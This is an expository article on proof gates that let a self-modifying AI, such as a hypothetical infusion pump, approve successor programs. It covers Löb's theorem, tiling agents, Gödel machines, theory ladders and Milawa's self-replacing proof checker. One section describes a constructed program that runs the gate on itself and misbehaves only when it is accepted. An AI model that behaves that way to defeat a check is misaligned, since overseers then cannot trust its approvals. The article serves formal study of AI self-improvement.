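# Self-Trust or Specification: What Limits an AI That Approves Its Successors by Proof?

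## What is a proof gate, and what would count as stopping it?

A proof gate is a procedure that accepts a proposed computer program only if a checker accepts a formal proof that the program meets a stated condition. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that software has some property instead of relying on testing alone. AI researchers became interested in proof gates because of systems that might rewrite themselves. Such a system proposes a successor, a program that would replace it or act on its behalf, and the successor takes over only if it comes with a proof. The best-known design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003.

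A proof gate is attractive because a proof covers every case its statement mentions, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. There are two kinds of doubt about it. The first is logical. Löb's theorem keeps a system from proving that its own kind of reasoning is sound, so the system may be unable to approve a successor that reasons as it does. The second is about what to prove, and whether anyone can tell from a theorem about a program what the program will do once it is running a machine in a hospital. Researchers disagree about which of these problems would stop a proof gate.

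Something close to a proof gate has existed since 1997, when Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described how a computer can safely run software from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The stranger attaches a proof that the code obeys the policy. The computer uses the code to work out a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy, and a short program checks that the attached proof proves that formula. Finding the proof can be slow and may need a person's help, but checking it is quick. The owner has to trust the checking program and the policy, but not the stranger. If somebody tampers with the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered code is safe too.

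A gate for successors has four parts. The theory T is the set of axioms and inference rules in which the proofs are written. The checker is the program that decides whether a text is a valid proof in T. The specification is the formal condition the successor must meet, and the model is a mathematical description of the successor and its surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose much the same parts for AI systems in general, which they call the world model, safety specification and verifier (their verifier may also return a bound on the probability of failure). They require a model because without one a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, and harm depends on what those outputs do in the world.

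A self-modifying system can contain a proof checker without having a proof gate. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) presents an agent that rewrites its own tools and workflow for proving theorems, and its answers count as solved when the proof checker Lean accepts them. A proof gate needs proofs about how the rewritten agent will behave, but these proofs are about mathematics problems.

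### A pump that may replace its own software

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as painkillers, insulin or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. A common kind, the patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, lets patients press a button for extra pain relief. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set* (2024) summarises the full set of requirements that the Open PCA Pump project publishes for such a device. The pump normally runs at a low basal rate. It responds to a valid request by delivering a prescribed volume at a higher rate, then returns to the basal rate. A clinician can also order a further dose. Most of the alarms respond to hardware faults, but some are meant to prevent an overdose.

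Real pumps go wrong fairly often. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010). In one case, a software fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register a single typed zero as two zeros. Pump software can exceed 100,000 lines, and the FDA has worked with university researchers on reference specifications that manufacturers can use to verify their own products. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) applies formal methods to a device already on the market, the T34 syringe driver. So proving properties of pump software is demanding but possible. The invented part of the example is that this pump's program may write a new version of itself and install it once the gate accepts it.

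Suppose the hospital's engineers settle on a simple specification: the pump never delivers more than L millilitres in any hour. Write V(t) for the total volume delivered by second t. The gate then demands a proof in T of the following statement, S:

For every run of the successor that the model allows, and for every t, V(t + 3600) − V(t) ≤ L.

A run is a sequence of button presses, sensor readings and motor commands. The model has to convert motor commands into volume. For a syringe pump, it can do this using geometry. Each motor step pushes the plunger a distance d along a barrel of cross-sectional area a, so n steps deliver n × a × d.

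### From an accepted proof to a safe patient

When the gate approves a successor, the hospital is relying on four inferences in a row:

1. The checker accepts the text, so a proof of S exists in T.
2. A proof of S exists in T, so S is true.
3. S is true of the model, so it is true of the program running on the real pump.
4. The real pump satisfies S, so patients are safe.

A bug in the checker, or a fault in the computer that runs it, breaks inference 1. Designers limit the danger by keeping the checker small. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, used a prover in which only a small core of code must be trusted, and a separate small tool can recheck its proofs. Their *What the Proofs Assume* still lists a correct prover as an assumption, though they think a failure there is very unlikely.

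Inference 2 depends on T. It is written □S → S, where □S is the formal sentence stating that a proof of S exists in T. The collection of all such statements, one for each sentence, is the soundness schema. For the pump, it is enough that T is consistent and the model is computable; a proof of S then guarantees that S is true. If some run in the model broke the hourly limit, a finite calculation would show it, and T could reproduce that calculation as a proof of S's negation. T would then prove both S and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. The seL4 developers also assume that their logic is consistent, and remark that an inconsistency would be a more serious problem for mathematics than a flaw in one kernel.

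The self-trust problem also affects inference 2, though nobody has to doubt that T is sound. The pump's successor will have its own gate and will install later versions based on proofs in T. The obvious argument that those later versions are safe needs a proof, inside T, that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out that proof for any consistent theory of ordinary strength, so the running program cannot prove that the inference is good, even if it is.

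Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of what a verifier can prove: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Such a theorem can be true of a harmful system either because the assumptions are false in the real world (the real-world gap, which breaks inference 3) or because the requirements are the wrong ones (the specification gap, which breaks inference 4).

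The assumptions can be as ordinary as the width of a syringe barrel. In June 2023 Cardinal Health began distributing syringes whose dimensions differed from those of an earlier brand, although both carried only the word "monoject" on the barrel. The FDA's *Do Not Use Cardinal Health Monoject Syringes with Syringe Pumps and PCA* (2023) warned that pumps loaded with the new syringes might overdose or underdose patients. By then the agency had over a dozen reports of delayed or inaccurate therapy, but it knew of no deaths. In the model above, a barrel 5 percent wider than assumed delivers about 10 percent more drug per motor step. The patient then gets more than L, even though the proof of S is still valid and the program runs as the engineers intended.

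The computer is also part of the surroundings. The seL4 developers assume that the hardware works as their formal model predicts, that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a proper state. They tell readers who are worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real outcome. With one step a second and ε at one in a million, a pump's guarantee falls to about 92 percent after a day.

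Inference 4 can fail even when the model of the pump is accurate in every detail. The FDA's white paper mentions screens that leave it unclear whether staff should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If the pump expects kilograms and a nurse enters 154, the weight in pounds of a 70-kilogram patient, the patient gets 2.2 times the correct dose. The hourly limit L may not catch the error, since it has to be high enough for a patient who weighs 154 kilograms. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives a simpler example. A program must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. Whoever wrote the specification wanted 2 and 7 but forgot to rule out the trivial answer. Smith concludes that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with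 each other, and he would rather call it a proof of relative consistency.

### Refusal and false approval

A gate can fail by refusal, when it rejects a safe successor, or by false approval, when it accepts an unsafe one. Refusal can also harm patients. If the pump's present program suffers from key bounce and the successor would fix it, a gate that finds no acceptable proof leaves the faulty program in use. But engineers can see a refusal in the log, whereas a false approval looks just like a correct one until a patient is harmed.

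Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a gate can trivially avoid wrong approvals by rejecting everything, or avoid blocking good updates by accepting everything. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can avoid both errors for all programs. To show this, they construct a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision is wrong.

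A proof gate falls on the cautious side of this result. If its proof system is sound, it accepts only updates that raise the formal score by which Moser and colleagues measure improvement, but it misses infinitely many true improvements. A computer could in principle list every update the gate would accept by running through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the true improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many, adding them to the list of accepted updates would give a complete list of true improvements, which is impossible. This limit comes from computability and would hold even for a gate with no self-trust problem. It does not establish how many of the missed updates anyone would want to install.

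The guarantee against wrong approvals covers only the formal score. In a second construction by Moser and colleagues, that score measures performance under a time limit. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to earn any credit. Each update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. After five updates, every approval has been correct by the timed score, which has risen from zero to five, but the number of tasks the program solves at any speed has fallen from ten to five.

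"Stopping" a proof gate can therefore mean either that no safe successor passes or that passing is no evidence of safety. Let p be the share of safe proposals that the gate accepts and q the share of unsafe ones. The first case is when p is zero. The second is when p equals q, and the hospital would do as well choosing proposals at random. Suppose half of all proposals are safe. If p is 10 percent and q is 0.1 percent, the gate rejects most safe proposals, but only about one in a hundred approved successors is unsafe. If q is also 10 percent, half of the approved successors are unsafe. The self-trust problem lowers p. A wrong specification or a wrong model mostly raises q, though an overly strict specification lowers p. For example, a rigid hourly limit would rule out a pump that lets a clinician order a large dose in an emergency.

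### When a difficulty binds

These difficulties are not new. In a research agenda that grew out of a 2015 conference, Russell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot use formal methods in the obvious way to gain assurance about systems that work like itself. They add that formal verification is hard to apply to physical systems, and call for a theory linking functional specifications to physical states of affairs. They also note that nobody can verify a specification, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. They do not rank these difficulties.

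Economists have a useful test for ranking them. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which of a poor country's many economic distortions a government should tackle first. They chose the most binding constraint, the one whose relaxation has the largest direct effect on welfare, which need not be the biggest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing does almost nothing if firms have little wish to invest. Removing one distortion while another remains can even do harm. If a country protects both a finished product and the parts that go into it, cutting the tariff on parts draws more resources into an industry that was already too large.

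The corresponding test for a proof gate is to imagine one difficulty fully solved and the others unchanged. The difficulty is a binding constraint if the gate then approves safe successors it used to refuse, or refuses unsafe ones it used to approve. Suppose somebody solves self-trust for the pump. If S and the model are good, the gate begins to approve useful successors that it previously had to refuse, so self-trust was binding. If S ignores the confusion over units, some of the newly approved programs will be dangerous, and the hospital could end up worse off than when the gate refused them all, much as in the tariff case.

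The test can miss difficulties that occur together. A successor may be unsafe because its screen confuses units and its model assumes the wrong syringe. If only one fault is corrected, the gate still approves a dangerous program, so neither fault appears binding, although correcting both would change the outcome. Pairs of difficulties therefore need testing as well as single ones. Which difficulty is binding also depends on the successor, just as Hausmann and colleagues found that binding constraints vary from country to country. A pump program that only controls doses, and has no gate of its own, doesn't face the self-trust problem.

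## Why does a proof gate refuse a successor as strong as itself?

When a pump program considers a successor that has its own gate, all it can establish in advance about later versions is that each will come with a proof in T. It still has to infer "this version is safe" from "T proves that this version is safe", and Löb's theorem shows why T cannot supply that step.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that means "I am provable". Martin Löb answered three years later that such a sentence is always provable. His answer rests on a theorem about every sentence φ:

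If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Here T can be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or any stronger theory whose axioms a computer can recognise. The converse is trivial because once T proves φ, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", which follows from φ. So T proves □φ → φ for exactly the sentences φ it already proves.

For example, let φ be the statement that pump program number 17 obeys the hourly limit. T can prove "if T proves that program 17 obeys the limit, then it does" only if T can prove outright that program 17 obeys the limit. This limitation is no reason to doubt T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out, everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers. But Peano arithmetic can prove the formal version of that fact for a given statement only if it can already prove the statement itself,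 in which case the formal version isn't needed.

The proof uses three rules about provability:

- **Rule 1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite text, and checking it is a routine calculation. T can reproduce any such calculation, so it can prove that the text is a proof of φ.
- **Rule 2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, anyone can put one after the other and add ψ as the last line.
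- **Rule 3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is Rule 1 as a statement inside T. Rule 1 needs an actual proof of φ, while Rule 3 works on the mere supposition that one exists.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. We can give each sentence a code number, so a sentence about numbers can also be about sentences, including itself. The diagonal lemma uses this to produce an L that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Programmers do something similar when they write a program that prints its own source code.

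Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines in turn:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma provides this.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Apply Rule 1 to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). Apply Rule 2 to line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Apply Rule 2 again, inside line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is Rule 3.
6. □L → □φ. Combine lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ. Combine line 6 with the assumption that □φ → φ.
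8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
9. □L. Apply Rule 1 to line 8.
10. φ. Combine lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. By then, T has proved that if L is provable, so is φ. The assumption lets T infer φ from the provability of φ, which is enough to prove L and therefore φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

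Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the problem. Löb's theorem puts no limit on proof length, whereas a real computer has limited memory and time. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources. It concerns a numbered family of statements, where the permitted proof length grows with the number. Suppose T proves that each statement in the family is true if it has a proof within its length limit. Then, provided the limits grow fast enough, T proves every statement in the family from some point on.

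### A parent that builds an agent like itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the theorem to AI systems that build other AI systems. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which an agent approves building a very similar agent with the same goal, which can approve another, and so on.

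Their parent agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves its goal. Its successor follows the same rule. Write Good(b) for "action b achieves the goal". By reading the successor's source code, the parent can prove:

For every action b, if the successor does b, then □Good(b).

The successor's code triggers an action only after its checker has accepted a proof, so a proof exists for every action it takes. The parent can know this without predicting which actions the successor will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid requiring such predictions, because a successor whose every action the parent can work out beforehand is hardly smarter than the parent.

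To approve the successor, however, the parent has to prove something else:

For every action b, if the successor does b, then Good(b).

The two statements differ only by the provability operator □. To remove it, the parent must prove □Good(b) → Good(b), the licence for b, for every action b open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T proves the licence for b only if T proves Good(b). The parent would therefore have to prove that every available action is good, including the bad ones that the successor would never take.

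The parent does not have this problem with its own actions, because when it acts it already has a proof of Good(b) and needs no further theorem about the reliability of T. For the successor's actions, it has only the assurance that some proof will exist when the successor acts.

For example, suppose the agents can write to two registers, storage cells that each hold a number. The goal is to fill them with numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Success pays 20 dollars, doing nothing pays 0, and a wrong answer costs 1,000 dollars. The only solution is 2 and 6, in either order. The parent is deciding whether to build a successor that will write a pair only after proving in T that the pair is right.

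For the pair 2 and 6, T can prove by simple arithmetic that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. The licence "if T proves that this pair is right, then it is right" follows because the pair is right.

Now take 3 and 5, whose sum is also 8 but whose product is 15. The licence for this pair is, in effect, "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". T can prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, so if it also proved the licence, it could prove that it never proves 3 × 5 = 12. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so if there is any statement a theory doesn't prove, that theory is consistent. T would therefore have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

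If T is consistent, the successor will never write 3 and 5. But the parent cannot prove this from the successor's design, so it cannot rule out losing 1,000 dollars. With numbers this small, the parent could solve the puzzle itself and then check that the successor writes 2 and 6. It could not do this if the successor's purpose were to find answers that the parent cannot find.

If the registers can hold any whole number, the parent needs one proof that covers every pair, so even a separate licence for each pair would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the statement "the number x does not encode a proof of a contradiction". Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular number by decoding the number and checking the result. It cannot prove it for all numbers at once, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

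### Expected utility and Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle for agents that compare expected utilities, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The obstacle is therefore not limited to agents with a goal they either achieve or miss. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component, the suggester, that proposes alternatives. The agent takes an alternative only if it comes with a valid proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Otherwise, it takes the default action.

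Anyone who believes what T proves can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. To repeat that reasoning about a successor of the same design, the agent needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory. Fallenstein and Soares show that the argument works if the agent has this schema. They then let both agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can formalise nearly all of mathematics. ZFC cannot prove its own soundness schema, so the argument fails, even for rewrites that change almost nothing.

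They argue that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem. A Gödel machine cannot prove that another Gödel machine with the same theory is consistent. It also has difficulty evaluating the alternative of staying as it is, which it must prove is worse than switching. It cannot prove that its present theory is consistent, and an inconsistent machine could find a "proof" in favour of any action, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot prove that a rewrite would do strictly better than carrying on.

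### Why each successor needs a weaker theory

Löb's theorem stops T from proving its own soundness schema. A stronger theory can prove that schema for T, so the simplest way to let a parent approve a successor is to give the parent the stronger theory.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a ladder of such theories. The lowest, T₀, is ZFC. T₁ contains T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms stating that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀, and the same argument no longer justifies another. A pump that started at T₇ and replaced its software once a week would reach T₀ in seven weeks. It could continue with theories weaker than ZFC, such as Peano arithmetic, which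 ZFC can prove sound, but the theories would keep getting weaker.

Starting higher up still allows only a finite number of rewrites. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite ordinals. The first of these, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The corresponding theory, T_ω, contains the axioms of every finite level. A parent that uses T_ω can approve a successor at any finite level, however high, but it has to pick one. If it picks level one million, at most a million rewrites can follow.

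The same thing happens from any higher ordinal. The ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. An endless descending chain would be a collection without a smallest member, since each step leads to something smaller still. So every chain of this kind ends after finitely many rewrites, however high it starts. (There are repairs that avoid a well-ordered ladder altogether, at a price.)

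### What a weaker theory can no longer prove

With each step down, the agent can prove less mathematics. The clearest loss is in the number of rewrites its theory can support, which is seven for T₇ and only six for T₆. The weaker theory also cannot prove some ordinary-looking facts about numbers that the stronger one can.

Goodstein's theorem is a good example. Take a whole number. Write it as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3, then subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. Continue, raising the base by one each time. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and it keeps growing for an astronomical number of steps before it comes down. Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

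Suppose the bottom of the ladder is Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence from 4, or from any other particular starting number, reaches 0. It cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which covers all starting numbers together, but the theory one rung up can. Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the sequence from n reaches 0. The axioms added one rung up let us conclude from this that the sequence does reach 0 for every n.

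This matters to a gate because many safety conditions require a program to finish its work. For example, a program might accept any number and compute its Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0. An agent one rung up can prove that this program always stops. Its successor, after one more rewrite, can't prove this and would have to refuse a program that its parent could have approved. Pump software doesn't need Goodstein sequences, so its engineers might never notice the difference. The loss is more troubling for an AI system that is supposed to become more capable with each version, because its theory gets weaker every time.

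### A refusal, not a false approval

Löb's theorem shows that certain proofs do not exist, and a gate that finds no proof refuses the successor. The theorem never causes a sound theory to prove that a dangerous successor is safe, nor does it lead the gate to prove that the successor is dangerous. In the register example, a parent that declines to build the successor and does nothing else ends up with 0 dollars, missing a chance to earn 20 but not risking 1,000.

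Trying to force the gate to approve an equally strong successor can make its theory inconsistent. An engineer who thinks T is obviously sound might add its soundness schema as new axioms. If these axioms cover only the old theory, the new theory still cannot prove its own soundness. The engineer could instead write axioms that apply to the enlarged theory itself, which Fallenstein and Soares note is possible using the diagonal lemma. But the resulting theory can prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

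The ten lines of Löb's proof can then be used to approve any successor. If φ is replaced with "this successor never exceeds the hourly limit", the new axioms supply the assumption for line 7, and line 10 is the desired conclusion. The same steps work for a pump that empties its syringe in a minute, and the checker would be right to accept that proof because every step follows the rules of the theory. The original gate had a low p and kept q low as well. With the new axioms, a competent search for proofs raises both to 100 percent, so the hospital can't use approval to tell safe successors from unsafe ones.

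### What the authors did not claim

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state in a footnote that they are not claiming that this difficulty will block AI. When Yudkowsky announced the draft in June 2013, he warned that nobody had reviewed it, that it might contain mathematical errors, and that its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. The paper uses first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", because logicians have already worked out how theories in that language can refer to themselves. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this logic fits most real environments badly. The main exception he gave was a computer chip, which engineers build so that each part is in a definite state, though this uses some energy.

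The chip is also why Yudkowsky thought proofs might be relevant. A self-modifying system does its early rewriting inside a computer, where the effects of a change are highly predictable. Testing leaves some chance of disaster with each change, and these chances accumulate. If every rewrite independently has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic fault, a system has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 rewrites without one. Proofs do not add a separate risk each time, as long as their axioms are true. He suggested only that something like proof might suit certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of a system's development, not that all AI must work by proof.

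Yudkowsky defended the unrealistic model by comparing it to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But anyone who couldn't describe even the unlimited player would be confused about the game. He thought self-modification might be similar, though he added that nobody could be certain. The comparison is a reason to study the obstacle, but it doesn't show that a working system would ever face it, since engineers might build one that never relies on this kind of proof.

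Researchers have not settled how far the obstacle extends beyond formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code and expect related problems in other frameworks. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

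## Which successors can be approved without self-trust?

A gate faces the Löbian obstacle when it must infer "this is safe" from "T proves that this is safe" without access to the proof. Many software changes don't require that inference. An infusion pump's gate might have to approve a new dosing program, a new proof checker, or a new version that will itself decide what to install next, and it must prove a different statement in each case.

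| Kind of approval | What the parent must prove |
|---|---|
| Direct approval | For every run and every second t, the successor's commanded rate c(t) is at most R. |
| Checker replacement | For every text x and sentence φ, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then □φ. |
| Delegation | For every later version v, if the successor installs v, then v obeys the hourly limit. |

### Direct approval

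Suppose R is the highest rate that the engineers allow, and the last instruction in the successor's control loop sends the motor the smaller of the requested rate and R. The commanded rate then cannot exceed R. The gate can prove this without anyone understanding the code that computes the request, even if that code is a dose planner far more sophisticated than anything in the old pump, provided the code has no other way to reach the motor.

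The hourly limit of L millilitres is only slightly harder to prove. Each second, the successor adds up the volume it has commanded over the last 3,599 seconds, h, and then commands the smaller of the requested volume and L − h. The total for those 3,600 seconds is then at most h + (L − h), which is L. The same holds for every other stretch of 3,600 seconds, so in the model the pump never exceeds the limit. Provability appears in neither the statement nor its proof. The hospital's engineers still have to believe what T proves, but the pump can work without a theorem that T's proofs are trustworthy.

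A limiter like this can also make a proof-seeking successor acceptable by restricting it to actions that the parent can prove are good.

The proof does not show that the successor does its job well, since a program that delivers nothing would pass. The guarantee also holds only as long as the limiter stays in place, so the engineers would have to keep the limiter in memory that no version can rewrite.

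### Checker replacement and delegation

Suppose the pump's checker is slow, and a successor has a faster one. The gate needs a proof that the new checker is no more lenient than the old one. In the table, □φ means that the old checker would accept some proof of φ, so the statement means that the old checker could also have accepted whatever the new one accepts.

This statement resembles the soundness schema, but it ends in □φ instead of φ. T can easily prove some statements of this form. For example, if the new checker is an exact copy of the old one, the statement reduces to "if φ is provable, then φ is provable". Löb's theorem does not prevent T from proving this.

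But the engineers have to write the right rule. If the rule lets the gate install a checker only after proving that every program the checker lets through will obey the hourly limit, the gate has to remove the □ after all. It would then refuse even an exact copy of the checker it already uses.

Delegation always requires removing the □, because the successor will install later versions based on proofs that nobody has found yet. Löb's theorem therefore blocks delegation, but not direct approval or checker replacement.

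### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Checker replacement has a full-scale working example in Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, calls it an "academic strength" imitation of ACL2, an established prover that engineers have used to verify processors and other hardware. Provers of this type reason in large steps, and a programming error in the code for one of those steps could let them accept a false statement. The usual protection is to make the prover write out every proof in tiny steps for a simple program to check. Davis wanted to show in advance that the large steps were safe, so that the prover would not have to write out the tiny ones.

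*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa, a theorem prover that starts from a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of those lines define the first proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only the primitive rules of Milawa's logic. The rest process commands. A user can define a function, submit a proof of a theorem, or give the command "switch", which makes the kernel use a different checker from then on. The user supplies the new checker as an ordinary function in Milawa's logic.

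Before the kernel obeys a switch command, the user must have proved a formula called the fidelity claim, and the current checker must have accepted the proof. Slightly simplified, the claim is:

For every x that the new checker accepts, Level 1 accepts some p with the same conclusion as x.

Both checkers must work from the same axioms and previously proved theorems. If the user has not proved the claim, the kernel stops with an error.

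One of the rules added at Level 2 shows how such a proof goes. The rule allows a single step from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it does have these two:

- For any A, "not A, or A" is a theorem.
- From "A or B" and "not A, or C", infer "B or C".

Setting C to A in the lower rule gives "B or A". Davis wrote a function that takes any Level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds these steps to make a Level 1 proof of "B or A". Davis then proved that the function's output has the form of a proof, that it has the right conclusion, and that Level 1 accepts it. With a function like this for every new rule, one can convert any Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof step by step, and the fidelity claim follows.

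The method saves time because nobody has to carry out the conversion. Moore, in *Milawa*, emphasises that Davis proves the low-level proof exists, and that the prover doesn't have to generate it.

The fidelity claim is about a function in mathematical logic, but the computer runs a Lisp program. The kernel therefore gives Lisp the same definition that it records in the logic and prevents users from redefining functions later. Otherwise, someone could prove the fidelity of one checker and then run another.

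The claim rules out only false approval. Davis and Myreen point out that a new checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install but useless. They let each new level also accept all the lower-level steps, so that it still accepts every proof the earlier levels did.

### Ten replacements

Milawa moves from Level 1 to Level 11 in ten switches. A direct jump would be impractical because a proof of Level 11's fidelity in Level 1 or Level 2 steps was far too large for Davis's computers. But each level shortens proofs enough to make the next level's fidelity proof feasible.

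Davis and Myreen measured the effect by constructing the same proof at every level. The proof is about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions, which can work out, for example, that the factorial of 5 is 120. Sizes are in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What the new checker adds | Size of the example proof | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
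| 1 | Primitive rules only | Attempt failed | – |
| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Tracking which terms are equal | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of the main steps in rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
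| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Level 2 and Level 11, the checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. Davis and Myreen caution that the gain depends heavily on the proof. For instance, a better method of splitting cases hardly helps a proof that consists mostly of rewriting.

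The replacements required large proofs that took a long time to check. The fidelity proof for Level 2 involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes, although about 80 percent of the definitions and theorems were general groundwork. The whole sequence has 13,563 theorems and fills 8.4 gigabytes. Nearly half of it, measured in conses, went into reaching Level 10. Davis ran the proofs on several computers and Lisp systems, and a complete check took from 19 hours to 13 days. Some systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

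Davis found all these proofs with the help of the Level 11 prover, before there was any reason to trust it. This did no harm, because Davis then translated each proof into steps that a lower level could check. Davis remarks that relying on Level 11 to check itself would have been like asking someone, "Do you ever lie?"

### Why the chain does not weaken

Milawa's levels all have the same strength, unlike the theories on the ladder T₇, T₆ and so on, which get weaker with each replacement. Each level accepts every Level 1 proof, and fidelity means that it accepts only conclusions that have a Level 1 proof. Level 11 therefore proves exactly the same theorems as Level 1, in fewer steps. Because no strength is lost, there is no limit in principle to the number of further replacements.

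Milawa does not contradict Löb's theorem either, because no level ever proves that Level 1's theorems are true. People have to assume this themselves, and assuming only that Level 1 is consistent is not enough. Suppose we know that Level 10 is faithful. It has accepted the claim that Level 11 is faithful, so a Level 1 proof of that claim exists. But a consistent system can prove false claims, so to conclude that Level 11 is faithful, we also have to assume that what Level 1 proves is true.

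A consistent theory can prove a false fidelity claim. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) uses this theory to show that consistency is too weak a requirement for a related kind of system.

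The combined theory would be a disastrous basis for a kernel like Milawa's. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the combined theory proves that every sentence is provable. It therefore proves the fidelity claim for any checker, even one that accepts a blank page as a proof of any sentence, and the kernel would install that checker.

Consistency was enough for the hourly limit because a finite calculation would reveal any violation. But if a fidelity claim is false, some Level 1 proof does not exist, and no finite search through possible proofs can establish that.

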